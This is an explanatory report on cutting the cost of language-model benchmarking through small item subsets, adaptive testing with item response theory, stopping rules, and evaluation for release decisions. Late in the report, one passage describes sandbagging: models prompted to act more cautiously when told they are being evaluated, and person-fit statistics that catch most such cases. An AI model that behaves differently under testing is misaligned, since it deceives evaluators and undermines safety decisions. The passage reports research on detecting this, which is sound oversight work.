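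The number of items is also only a rough guide to what a test costs. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) found that an average question about faulty tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as one about world religions. A subset of 50 long items can therefore cost more to run than 1,000 short ones.

### The smallest gap a short test can resolve

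Evaluators usually judge a short test by how well its ranking correlates with the full benchmark's. The correlation can be high even when the test can't order similar models, because most pairs of models on a broad leaderboard have very different scores.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, propose a more informative measure. They group pairs of models by the difference in their scores on the full benchmark, in steps of half a point. For each group, they calculate how often the short test puts the two models in the same order as the full one. The *minimum detectable ability difference* is the smallest score difference at which the two tests order the models the same way at least 80% of the time.

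They compared four selection methods with two kinds of random sampling on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and GPQA. They used public results for 366 models on MMLU and 470 on the other three. In the main comparisons, they used 300 models to choose the items and the rest to check the selection. They repeated this 50 times with different splits of the models and items.

| Benchmark | Items | Method | Minimum detectable difference |
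|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10 | Random | 20 points |
| MMLU | 10 | tinyBenchmarks | 12.5 points |
| MMLU | 500 | Random | 2 points |
| MMLU | 500 | tinyBenchmarks | 2 points |
| BBH | 10 | tinyBenchmarks | 16 points |
| BBH | 10 | Anchor Points | 6 points |
| BBH | 100 | tinyBenchmarks | 4 points |
| BBH | 1,000 | tinyBenchmarks | 1 point |

With 10 items, no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BBH or 6.5 on GPQA. Anchor Points did best at this size, so selecting items carefully is worthwhile for someone who can run only 10 and wants a rough ordering. With about 250 items or more, random sampling was competitive with the other methods, and all of them could distinguish models about 2 points apart. On GPQA, which has only 448 items, the same was true at 200.

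Anchor Points was the best method with 10 items and the worst with 1,000. At the larger size on MMLU-Pro, 47% of its groups contained a single item, while the largest 10% of groups held half the benchmark. Each of those large groups had only one item to represent it.

Short tests are least useful for choosing between similar models, which is what many buyers want to do. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, no method could distinguish models whose scores differed by less than 5 points, and 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other. Even with 1,000 items, most methods needed a difference of at least 2 points, and 21% of the pairs were within 2 points of each other.

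A short test can still be good at finding the top model, since that model is usually well ahead of most others. Among the 32 models, the top-ranked one was far enough ahead of two-thirds of the others for a 25-item test to rank it above them reliably. A mid-ranked model was far enough from only a third of the others for the test to order them reliably.

The 80% standard is also much weaker than the standard for detecting a difference between two models. The better model only has to score higher on the short test, by any amount, and the ranking can be wrong for one pair in five. With randomly chosen items, this requires a true gap of 0.84 × √(d/n), where d is the disagreement rate and n is the number of items. An 80% chance of a statistically significant result requires a gap of 2.80 × √(d/n). With 250 items and 15% disagreement, these gaps are 2.1 and 6.9 points. An evaluator who says a test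 "resolves 2 points" should therefore state which standard it meets.

Selected items might rank models well only on the questions they were chosen from. Yauney and colleagues checked this with questions that had played no part in the selection. Tests drawn from a whole benchmark ranked models almost as well on the new questions, and tests drawn from one subject at a time did slightly worse.

### When a random draw goes wrong

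In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also found random sampling hard to beat. They repeatedly drew random subsets from 70 benchmarks and compared the models' scores on each subset with their scores on the full benchmark. Most subsets gave small errors, but a few gave very large ones.

The large errors occur because models tend to fail the same items. If a draw contains too many easy ones, nearly every model's score goes up. Testing more models doesn't average this out, since they are all tested on the same items.

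Their remedy, BestRand, rejects unrepresentative draws:

1. Draw a random pool four times as large as the planned test.
2. Run five models on the pool and record their average scores.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of the planned size from the pool.
4. Keep the subset on which the five models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool.

Trying 128 subsets instead of one takes almost no extra compute, because the five models have already answered every item in the pool. The table gives the average error in points. The first two columns are averages over tests that keep 2% to 50% of the items.

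| Method | Text benchmarks | Agent benchmarks | Chosen using older models, tested on newer ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 2.9 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Random | 3.5 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Anchor Points | 6.5 | 8.3 | 8.2 |

Both studies support random sampling as the default for all but very short tests. They seem to disagree about Anchor Points, which had the smallest detectable difference at 10 items in Yauney and colleagues' study but almost twice the error of random sampling on text benchmarks in Ling and colleagues' study. This is partly because Yauney and colleagues measured errors in ranking, while Ling and colleagues mainly measured errors in scores. On 100 items from MMLU-Pro, Yauney and colleagues found that Anchor Points estimated scores less accurately than random sampling but ranked models better.

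Ling and colleagues' main comparison also gave each method results from only five earlier models, while the other study used 300. Methods that learn from past results improved when given results from more models, and with hundreds of models the best were about as accurate as BestRand. For a new or private benchmark, most evaluators have results from closer to five models than 300.

An unlucky draw of items harms a ranking less than the errors in scores suggest. If every model gets the same items and an easy set adds 5 points to each score, the order stays the same. BestRand is most useful when the scores will also be read as estimates of scores on the full benchmark.

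### How a ranking test ages

An item that 6 of 12 models pass separates 36 pairs of models. If 11 models in a newer set of 12 pass it, it separates only 11 pairs, and if all 12 pass, it separates none. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes this effect across a whole benchmark, where the share of items that help tell models apart shrinks as models improve.

As models improve, an item that all of them used to fail starts to separate them once some can pass it, so a benchmark can keep distinguishing models for as long as it has such items. A test made only of items with pass rates between 30% and 70% has none, and will probably stop distinguishing models sooner than the benchmark it came from. That is why the failed items are kept in reserve.

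*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares two generations of a benchmark item by item. It uses results from 66 models from before November 2023 on 567 MMLU items, and from 72 models from after June 2024 on 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. MMLU-Pro's designers made it harder than MMLU by adding wrong options to each question and having experts review the questions, but many items were still very easy for the newer models.

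MMLU-Pro had a smaller proportion of items with low discrimination, which the researchers measured as the correlation between passing an item and scoring well on the rest. Different models took each benchmark, so the results can't show which is harder, and the difference in models may also explain some of the improvement in discrimination. A few items in both benchmarks had discrimination close to zero or negative. These items may have ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key, so they are worth checking before they go into a short test.

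How many benchmarks count as worn out depends on the definition. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* when its top models' scores are too close together to distinguish, and classes 29 of 60 popular text benchmarks as highly saturated. Larger tests were less saturated, as one would expect if saturation is partly due to sampling error. Older tests were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

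The figure of 29 comes from an odd calculation. Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of n items as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. A test of 10,000 items therefore counts as having 100. Suppose the first and fifth models on such a test score 90% and 88%. By the ordinary formula, that gap is 4.5 standard errors, which is very strong evidence of a difference, yet the benchmark counts as highly saturated on their index. When they used the real number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from least to most saturated changed little. The index is reasonable for comparing benchmarks with one another, but it is poor evidence that half of them can no longer separate leading models.

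An old test may still be of some use if the evaluator examines the solutions as well as the scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses only items that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved. A language model compared new and older models' correct solutions in pairs and judged which showed more ability. The researchers used these judgements to predict how the new models would do on harder items. For 16 models, the squared error of the predictions was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as good as the average older one.

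That standard is easy to beat, but in tests on earlier periods in mathematics and science, the method failed to beat it in 4 of 10 cases. It also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, whose solutions looked unlike anything in the comparison set. For now, writing harder items is the more dependable way to keep ranking models.

### What a ranking test leaves out

A test that ranks models well can be almost useless for mapping what they can do. A 100-item version of MMLU averages fewer than two items for each of its 57 subjects, so it can't show which subjects a model is bad at. As with OccuBench, the scores also no longer estimate how well a model does in the subject. Between 33% and 75% of the models passed each of Pall's 134 most useful items, however easy or hard the subject as a whole might be.

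Items that test unusual abilities are among the first to be removed. An item that only one of 12 models passes separates just 11 pairs of models, so Ndzomga's rule would remove it. Yet it may be the most important item in the benchmark for a user who needs that task done, or for a safety team watching for a new ability. An item that only one model fails separates equally few pairs, and it may reveal a serious fault in an otherwise excellent model.

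*MemRiskBench* similarly argues that a short test can preserve the order of AI agents and still leave out whole types of risk or miss the most dangerous agents. Sampling from every type of risk fixed the coverage but did badly at identifying high-risk agents, so an evaluator has to check both coverage and how well the test identifies those agents.

Predicting results on the omitted items can't replace running them, because the predictions are based on earlier models' results. Suppose a new model can do a kind of proof that no earlier model could. If the short test contains no such proof, a method that relies on past results will predict that the new model fails every such proof, and the mistake will remain until somebody runs one of those items.

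## Adaptive testing step by step

A fixed test gives every model the same items, so a strong model spends much of it on questions it was almost certain to get right. In an adaptive test, the evaluator chooses each item based on the answers so far. The method resembles bisection but uses probabilities, so one lucky guess or careless slip has little effect on the result. In *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that exams such as the GRE and the TOEFL already work this way, and argue that AI evaluators should do the same.

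The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Calibrate the items. Run them all on many earlier models, then fit the item response formula to get each item's difficulty b and discrimination a.
2. Set a starting ability for the new model, usually 0, the average of the earlier models.
3. Give the new model the unused item with the most *Fisher information* at the current ability estimate.
4. Mark the answer and estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.
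5. Calculate the standard error of the estimate. Stop if it is below the target or the test has reached its maximum length. Otherwise go back to step 3.

### Choosing the most informative item

Fisher information measures how much an answer should narrow down the model's ability. If the model has probability P of passing an item, the information is

I = a²P(1 − P).

An item gives the most information when P is 50%, because an answer the evaluator could have predicted adds little. An item whose difficulty equals the model's ability therefore gives information of a²/4, where a is the item's discrimination, so doubling a quadruples the information.

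The total information is the sum of the information from each item, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that total. If every item has a = 1.5 and is at the ideal difficulty, each gives 0.5625. A standard error of 0.3 then needs a total of 1/0.3² = 11.1, which takes 20 items, and a standard error of 0.1 needs a total of 100, which takes 178.

| Gap between difficulty and ability | Chance of passing, if the item is too hard | Information per item | Items for a standard error of 0.3 | Items for 0.1 |
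|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.563 | 20 | 178 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.336 | 34 | 298 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.102 | 110 | 984 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.024 | 455 | 4,091 |

Items that are too easy are as uninformative as items that are too hard by the same amount. A fixed test for models of all levels has to include many items from the lower rows, while an adaptive test avoids them. An adaptive test still needs items that discriminate well. With a = 0.5, it takes 178 items to reach a standard error of 0.3, even if every item is of ideal difficulty.

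Abilities are usually scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 among the earlier models. On that scale, *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of medical questions, converts the standard error (SE) into a reliability of 1 − SE². A standard error of 0.3 gives a reliability of 0.91, and a standard error of 0.1 gives 0.99.

A reliability of 0.91 still leaves a wide margin of error. The 95% interval extends 0.59 on either side of the estimate, so on an item with an estimated 50% chance of success, the true chance could be anywhere from 29% to 71%. A success rate near 50% measured on 20 random items has the same margin of error. The big savings in adaptive testing come from using the formula to predict performance on thousands of items the model never sees, not from unusually precise answers on the 20 it does.

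### The first few items

Suppose a new model starts with an estimated ability of 0, and the bank has items with a = 1.5 at every difficulty. The model passes an item with b = 0. This single pass would be most probable if the model's ability were infinite, so the evaluator also assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable ability is then 0.49.

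The next item therefore has b = 0.49. If the model fails it, the estimate drops to 0.13. If it then passes an item with b = 0.13, the estimate rises to 0.41. The steps get smaller as answers accumulate, but after three items the standard error computed from the answers alone is still about 0.79.

Evaluators vary the details. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a system that picks at random from the five most informative items so that the same few don't come up in every test. It gives each model between 30 and 500 items. It also adds a floor to the formula to account for lucky guesses.

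The share of right answers on an adaptive test is almost meaningless, because the test chooses items that each model has about an even chance of getting right. Ling and colleagues warn that adaptive subsets may no longer represent the full benchmark and so need correction. The usual correction keeps the model's results on the items it answered, predicts its results on the rest from the formula, and averages over all the items. When ATLAS gives a model 41 of the 5,600 HellaSwag items in its bank, more than 99% of the results in that average are predictions.

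### When to stop

An evaluator who wants to place a model on the scale stops testing when the standard error falls to a target value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) distinguishes this kind of rule from one that stops when the evidence is strong enough to decide a question. Which rule needs fewer items depends on how close the decision is.

Two models can be separated at 95% confidence if their estimated abilities differ by at least 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²). With ideal items of a = 1.5, this takes four items per model when the estimates are 2 apart and 342 when they are 0.2 apart. A test that always stopped at a standard error of 0.3 would give every model 20 items, which is five times as many as the first pair needs and far too few for the second.

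The same holds for a threshold. Suppose a buyer only wants to know whether a model gets more than half of its documents right, and tests it on a random sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, 82 items are enough for 95% confidence if the true rate is 80%, because an error of up to 15 points can't put the result on the wrong side of 50%. If the true rate is 52%, the error has to be below 1 point, which takes 18,445 items. The buyer doesn't know the true rate in advance, so a rule that stops early in the easy case and continues in the hard one is useful. Such a rule needs somewhat more items than these figures, because the evaluator checks the results repeatedly.

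### Stopping when a ranking is clear

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) builds an adaptive test that stops this way and extends the method to scores between 0 and 1, such as a judge's rating of a summary. The expected score μ follows the usual curve, and the variance of the score is kμ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the scores are. The information is then μ(1 − μ)/k, which matches the earlier formula when k = 1/a².

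The program gives each model a few items, then ranks the models. Models that are clearly separated from their neighbours in the ranking get no more items. When a pair of neighbours is still uncertain, the program tests whichever model's results would reduce the uncertainty most per dollar, which is often the cheaper one. It stops when every pair of neighbours is separated at 95% or the money runs out, and reports any pairs still uncertain as ties.

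Each model gets different items, so the evaluator can't compare models by their answers to the same questions. The comparison instead relies on the fitted difficulties to correct for one model having had a harder test, so its accuracy depends on how well the items were calibrated.

Balkır and colleagues used 21 models and nine combinations of task and scoring method. The tasks included translation, summarization and finding personal data in text. Each time, they calibrated on 17 models and ranked the other four. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

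| Method, at equal cost | Average τ | τ on unfamiliar model families |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Fixed set of the most informative items | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Random items | 0.62 | 0.58 |

A τ of 0.75 means that about 88% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 81% for randomly chosen items. The adaptive test used 87 items on average for all four models together, or 2% of the full evaluation. Without this tight budget, the test would have needed roughly 30 to 100 items per model to meet its stopping rule.

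Adaptive testing has only a small lead over the fixed set, and each did better on four of the nine combinations. Adaptive testing helped more when the models came from families not used in the calibration. On one question-answering benchmark, the fixed set ranked these unfamiliar models in roughly reverse order, and nothing in its results revealed the error.

When the adaptive test ranked one model above another, it was right 99% of the time. But it reported 51% of pairs as ties, twice as many as the full data showed, so the 99% covers only about half the pairs. The confidence level applies to each pair separately, and Balkır and colleagues calculate that with five equally good models, the chance of at least one false ordering would be about 18%. The rule also doesn't adjust for checking the results after every item.

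### How much of the saving comes from adaptivity

Li and colleagues say that ATLAS cuts the number of items by up to 90% compared with the whole benchmark. Any short test uses far fewer items than the whole benchmark, so a comparison with a random subset of items is more informative.

ATLAS was calibrated on between 3,467 and 4,680 models per benchmark, all from a public leaderboard, and tested on several hundred others. The table gives the average error, measured against the full bank of items, for a target standard error of 0.1.

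| Benchmark | Items, ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Score error, ATLAS | Score error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |

ATLAS estimated ability better than the random subsets did. When the researchers converted the results into ordinary scores, the two methods were about equally accurate, and ATLAS used 30% to 59% fewer items, which is well short of a 90% reduction.

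The test on HellaSwag also used surprisingly few items, 41 compared with 178 in the worked example. The chosen items must have a discrimination above 3 to reach a standard error of 0.1 that quickly. If the standard error were right, the average error would be about 0.08, but on HellaSwag and WinoGrande it was nearly twice that, so the program probably underestimated the standard error there. Looser targets of 0.2 and 0.3 made little difference on HellaSwag, where the test stopped at its minimum of 30 items with an average error of about 0.16.

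Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, separated the effect of the fitted formula from the effect of choosing items adaptively. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, uses a fixed number of items and is calibrated on 102 models. They applied it to training checkpoints of six models on six benchmarks and compared it with two simpler methods that choose items at random. One averages the marks, and the other estimates ability with the fitted formula.

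| Measure (lower is better) | Method | 10 items | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank on a related benchmark | Random items, average | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random items, fitted ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Adaptive | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Jumps between successive checkpoints | Random items, average | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random items, fitted ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
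| | Adaptive | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

The fitted model alone accounted for about 60% of the improvement in predicted rank with 10 items and nearly all of it with 500. Choosing items adaptively mattered more for smoothing the training curve. At 500 items, the fitted model made the curve slightly jumpier, and adaptive selection halved the jumps.

Ai2's *Fluid language model benchmarking*, a summary from the institute where most of the researchers work, says that the method beat standard ones on MMLU with fifty times fewer items. The reduction was smaller on average across all six benchmarks, where 10 adaptive items did slightly worse than 500 random ones on both measures, but 50 did better.

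Part of the gain comes from avoiding questions with a wrong answer key. These questions tend to have low discrimination, so the algorithm rarely picks them. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabelled items in adaptive MMLU tests of 100 items, compared with 0.75 in random tests of the same length.

### Short safety tests

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tools to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. An item here is usually a request, and the model passes if it gives the response that the benchmark rewards, such as refusing to help with a crime. The results mostly reflected three tendencies: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of requests that are harmful in context.

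The researchers built a fixed 25-item test for each and compared it with random 25-item sets on models not used in calibration.

| Tendency | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness in refusing | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Harm in context | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

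They also ran adaptive tests on single benchmarks. On three of them, about ten adaptive items gave errors 18% to 34% lower than ten random items. If the error from random items falls with the square root of their number, ten adaptive items are about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. Ten random items would cut the cost of evaluation by the same 97% to 99% that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report for adaptive testing, but with a larger error.

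As with fixed subsets, the advantage over random selection shrinks as the test gets longer. At 25 items it was 4% to 21%, and at 50 items random selection matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score over all eight, about 55 random items matched 25 adaptive ones.

### Stopping with a guarantee and no ability model

An evaluator can also test adaptively without item response theory. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that each item's score lies between 0 and 1 and that the benchmark is a random sample from the domain. It needs no results from earlier models.

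They prove an upper and a lower bound on the number of items. To estimate a success rate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, an evaluator who checks the results after every item needs a number proportional to

[ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε)]/ε².

The upper bound means that some procedure needs no more than this many items, up to a constant factor. The lower bound means that no procedure can guarantee the result with a smaller order of magnitude. Most of the formula is familiar from Hoeffding's inequality. The extra term, ln ln(1/ε), is needed because the procedure may stop at any moment. It grows very slowly as ε shrinks, from 1.1 for an error of 5 points to 1.9 for an error of a tenth of a point.

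The lower bound covers the worst case, and an evaluator can do better if some kinds of item have predictable results. Cer-Eval looks for such kinds as it goes along:

1. Run a small first batch of items.
2. Divide the benchmark into groups of similarly worded items on which the model's results so far are alike.
3. Calculate the average score and the uncertainty in each group.
4. Run another item from the group where it will reduce the overall uncertainty most.
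5. Repeat from step 2 until the confidence interval is narrow enough, or the items run out.

If a model passes nearly all the items in one group and fails nearly all the items in another, a few items from each are enough, and the rest of the testing can focus on groups with mixed results.

Wang and colleagues report that Cer-Eval saves 20% to 40% of the items on real benchmarks. It saved 30% to 40% with GPT-4o on MMLU and on a set of mathematics problems when they accepted an error 1.5 times as large as the full benchmark would give. On AlpacaEval, which compares written answers, it saved only about 10%. All of its intervals contained the benchmark's true average.

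These savings are again relative to running every item. An evaluator who decided in advance to accept 1.5 times the error could draw a fixed random sample of 1/1.5² = 44% of the items and save 56%. Cer-Eval lets the evaluator stop as soon as a threshold question is settled, without choosing an acceptable error in advance. It also saved 5% to 10% at the full benchmark's own error level, where a fixed sample saves nothing.

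Cer-Eval assumes less, which explains most of the gap between 20–40% and 90%. An evaluator using a fitted ability model can treat 41 answers as evidence about 5,600 items because the answers of thousands of earlier models show how those items relate. Cer-Eval uses only the new model's answers and the wording of the questions, so its guarantee doesn't depend on that model resembling any earlier one.

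Pilditch's optstop program, from the UK AI Security Institute, also works without calibrated items. It gives items in random order, runs them repeatedly, and stops when the interval for the success rate is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. In nine trials, each with about 200 items and ten planned runs per item, it cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% with little change in the scores. Much of that saving presumably came from skipping repeats that would have added little information.

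Optstop offers a weaker guarantee than Cer-Eval. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. Early stopping is also risky when successes are rare. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and the estimate of its success rate would then look very precise. Optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated rate is below 1%. Pilditch warns against simply combining optstop with adaptive item selection, because this may make its stopping decisions invalid.

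### Models stronger than any in the calibration

Calibration can't rank items by difficulty if every earlier model failed them. Hofmann and colleagues explain that such items all get the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all the earlier ones quickly reaches these items, and the evaluator can no longer tell which to give next or how much a success on one should count.

A related problem occurs when a model's ability is far above the hardest items in the bank. If it is 3 units above them, each answer adds only 0.024 to the test's information, and the test needs 455 items to reach a standard error of 0.3. The warning signs are a long run of correct answers, a standard error that barely falls, and a test that ends at its maximum length. The remedy is to add harder items and calibrate again with newer models.

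An adaptive test loses less accuracy when the new models are closer to the ones it was calibrated on. Li and colleagues calibrated ATLAS on models released before May 2024 and tested it on 322 later ones. On a set of science questions, the average ability error rose from 0.084 to 0.126, and the score error rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. When they held out one family of models with an unusual design, the ability error rose only to 0.091. The later models were still open models from roughly the same period, so these results are weak evidence about how accurate ATLAS would be after a jump like the one from 2024 to the leading models of late 2026.

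### Several abilities forced into one

The algorithm picks the items that are most informative about a single ability, so if the benchmark tests two, it may pick items for only one of them. Suppose a bank contains geometry and translation items, and the geometry items have higher discrimination. The algorithm could then give a new model 20 geometry items and no translation items. The standard error would be small, but the predicted translation score would depend entirely on the assumption that geometry and translation ability are related in the new model as they were in earlier ones.

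A single ability can be a poor fit for results on safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. The single factor scored 0.32 on a common measure of misfit, where values below about 0.08 are acceptable. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that merely look harmful, a trade-off that a single "safety ability" would have hidden.

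Evaluators can check the fit before they use a bank. ATLAS fits a separate ability for each benchmark, and its misfit on the same measure ranged from 0.044 to 0.069. Hofmann and colleagues, however, got worse results from models with several abilities than from models with one ability per benchmark. Li and colleagues recommend a simpler safeguard called content balancing, which requires a minimum number of items from each subject.

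### Discrimination that was partly luck

With thousands of items and only a couple of hundred models, some items will separate strong models from weak ones almost perfectly by chance. The fitted discrimination of those items is too high, so the algorithm is more likely to select them.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by splitting their models into two halves and calibrating on each. On two benchmarks, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept 28% and 38% of their discrimination in the other. Since information depends on a², an item with 28% of its estimated discrimination gives about 8% of the estimated information. The test would stop far too early, and its standard error would be several times too small.

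A prior assumption that extreme values are unlikely largely fixed the problem by pulling the estimates towards the middle. The items then kept 68% and 76% of their discrimination. But at 68%, the true information is still less than half of the evaluator's estimate, so it's safer to check the standard errors on models held out of the calibration.

### Leaked items and unexpected answers

If a model was trained on some of the items, it may pass a hard item that it would otherwise have failed, which raises the estimate and makes the next item harder still. Adaptive tests are partly protected against leaks because each test uses only part of the item bank. In ATLAS, two models' tests had 11% to 23% of their items in common. But Balkır and colleagues point out that if the same informative items keep coming up, developers could train on those.

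Evaluators can look for answers that don't fit the estimated ability. Suppose a model of ability 0 is given an item with b = −2 and one with b = 2, both with a = 1.5. The chance that it passes the easy one and fails the hard one is 91%. The chance of the reverse is 0.2%, although both patterns score 1 out of 2. *Person-fit statistics* extend this comparison to a whole test. Zhuang and colleagues suggest using them to detect leaked items, since a model that fails easy questions and passes very hard ones has probably seen the hard ones before. An AI model can also produce this pattern without a leak if its strengths differ from those of the models used in the calibration.

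The same statistics can reveal *sandbagging*, deliberately behaving differently when tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave models a hidden instruction saying they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the models changed their behaviour only on certain requests, a person-fit check detected 80% to 100% of cases. When they became more cautious on everything, it detected only 35%, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing the new ability estimate with an older one detected 84% of those cases.

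They set the person-fit check to raise a false alarm for 10% of honest models, and they didn't test it on models trained to evade it. They ran it on 196 items. A short adaptive test would provide much less evidence, because the model has a near 50% chance of success on each item, so neither a right nor a wrong answer is surprising. An evaluator who wants to catch leaks, sandbagging or odd gaps should add some items that the model ought to pass easily and some that it ought to fail.

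### The cost of calibration

The savings reported so far leave out calibration. Balkır and colleagues calibrated on 17 models at four settings each, for a total of 68 full runs of the benchmark. Each later test saves about 98% of a full run, so it takes roughly 70 more models to make up for the calibration runs. Calibration also has to be repeated for every way of scoring the answers.

Calibration may take almost no extra work for a popular public benchmark, because leaderboards already publish results for each item. For a private benchmark with five models to test, running every item takes less work than calibrating, so Cer-Eval or a plain random sample is a better choice.

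### The comparison with human testing

Zhuang and colleagues argue that AI benchmarks have the same faults as the paper exams that adaptive tests replaced. They are long, they treat every question as equally important, and their total scores hide errors in the questions. A medical assistant that has to handle 20 diseases in combinations of up to three, for five age groups and ten levels of difficulty, faces 67,500 kinds of case. Testing each kind separately is impractical, but it is unnecessary if the results depend on a few underlying abilities.

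The argument assumes that AI systems are similar enough for one model's results to help predict another's. Zhuang and colleagues think they are, because most language models share an architecture, a training method and much of their data. They cite earlier research that used past experiments to predict models' performance and explained more than 95% of the variance. That is good evidence that overall results are regular, where large differences between models and tasks are easy to predict, but much weaker evidence that results on individual items are.

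In some ways models suit these methods better than people do. They don't get tired, and thousands of them can answer every item in a bank, which makes it easy to put all the items on one scale. Their ability also stays fixed during a test, although their answers vary.

The analogy between testing students and testing models is weakest for calibration. Exam boards can reuse a bank of questions because each year's students are much like the last. A new model may differ from earlier ones in its training or tools, or may have had access to a leaked copy of the bank. Also, 4,000 leaderboard models are less varied than 4,000 students because many of the models are near-copies. Zhuang and colleagues leave open whether human psychometrics can fully apply to AI or whether the field needs a separate "Machine Psychometrics".

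## Choosing the aim for a release or risk decision

A firm choosing a supplier, a developer replacing a model with a cheaper version, and a safety team approving a release may all look at the same test scores, but each needs to find out something different.

| Decision | What the evaluator has to establish | Result that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two models to buy | Which does better on the buyer's own tasks | A gap too large to be chance |
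| Whether a cheaper model can replace the current one | That any loss is smaller than a margin declared in advance | An interval for the gap that stays inside the margin |
| Whether to automate a task | The success rate on that task | An interval that lies above the rate the job requires |
| Whether a model has a dangerous ability | Its level on that ability | A clear success, or failure after determined attempts to get one |
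| Whether a new model needs a full safety assessment | How far it exceeds the last model assessed | An interval for the increase that lies wholly above or below the trigger |

Evidence for one row of the table is often useless for another. For example, if a new model's average score is within a point of the old model's, a safety team learns little, because all the change could be in one small part of the domain.

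### Establishing whether a dangerous ability is present

Some developers publish safety frameworks that specify in advance which abilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. A 2025 technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold is a level of ability, so a model's rank against other models doesn't affect whether it reaches the threshold.

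The report describes one way to measure that level. Novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps in an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the evaluator compares their success rates. The earlier formula for separate samples applies to two groups of people as well as to two models. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% with 80% power takes about 59 people in each group, and detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680, so a small trial could easily miss real help from the model.

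A score shows what a model did under one set of conditions, so it gives a lower bound on the model's ability. To approve a release, a developer usually needs an upper bound. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releases partly by citing upper bounds on the risk.

Benchmarks can supply such a bound only indirectly. If a model keeps failing tasks that are easier than the dangerous one, despite serious efforts to help it succeed, the evaluator can infer that it would also fail the dangerous one. This inference relies on a ranking of tasks by difficulty, and models often fail tasks ranked as easier while passing harder ones. It also stops working once the model passes the easier tasks, because the evaluator then loses the main argument that the model isn't dangerous, even without proof that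 it is.

The LessWrong post suggests testing models on unsolved problems, such as the open problems in FrontierMath. Models are less likely to solve all of these, but nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is, so a model's failure to solve one is only weak evidence of a limit on its capabilities.

### Rules that compare a new model with an old one

A full safety assessment is slow and expensive, so developers have used differences between models to decide when to run one. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. One criterion was an increase of "4x or more in Effective Compute" on automated tests in risk-relevant areas, and the other was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. *Effective compute* counts a more efficient training method as if it were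 extra computing power. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

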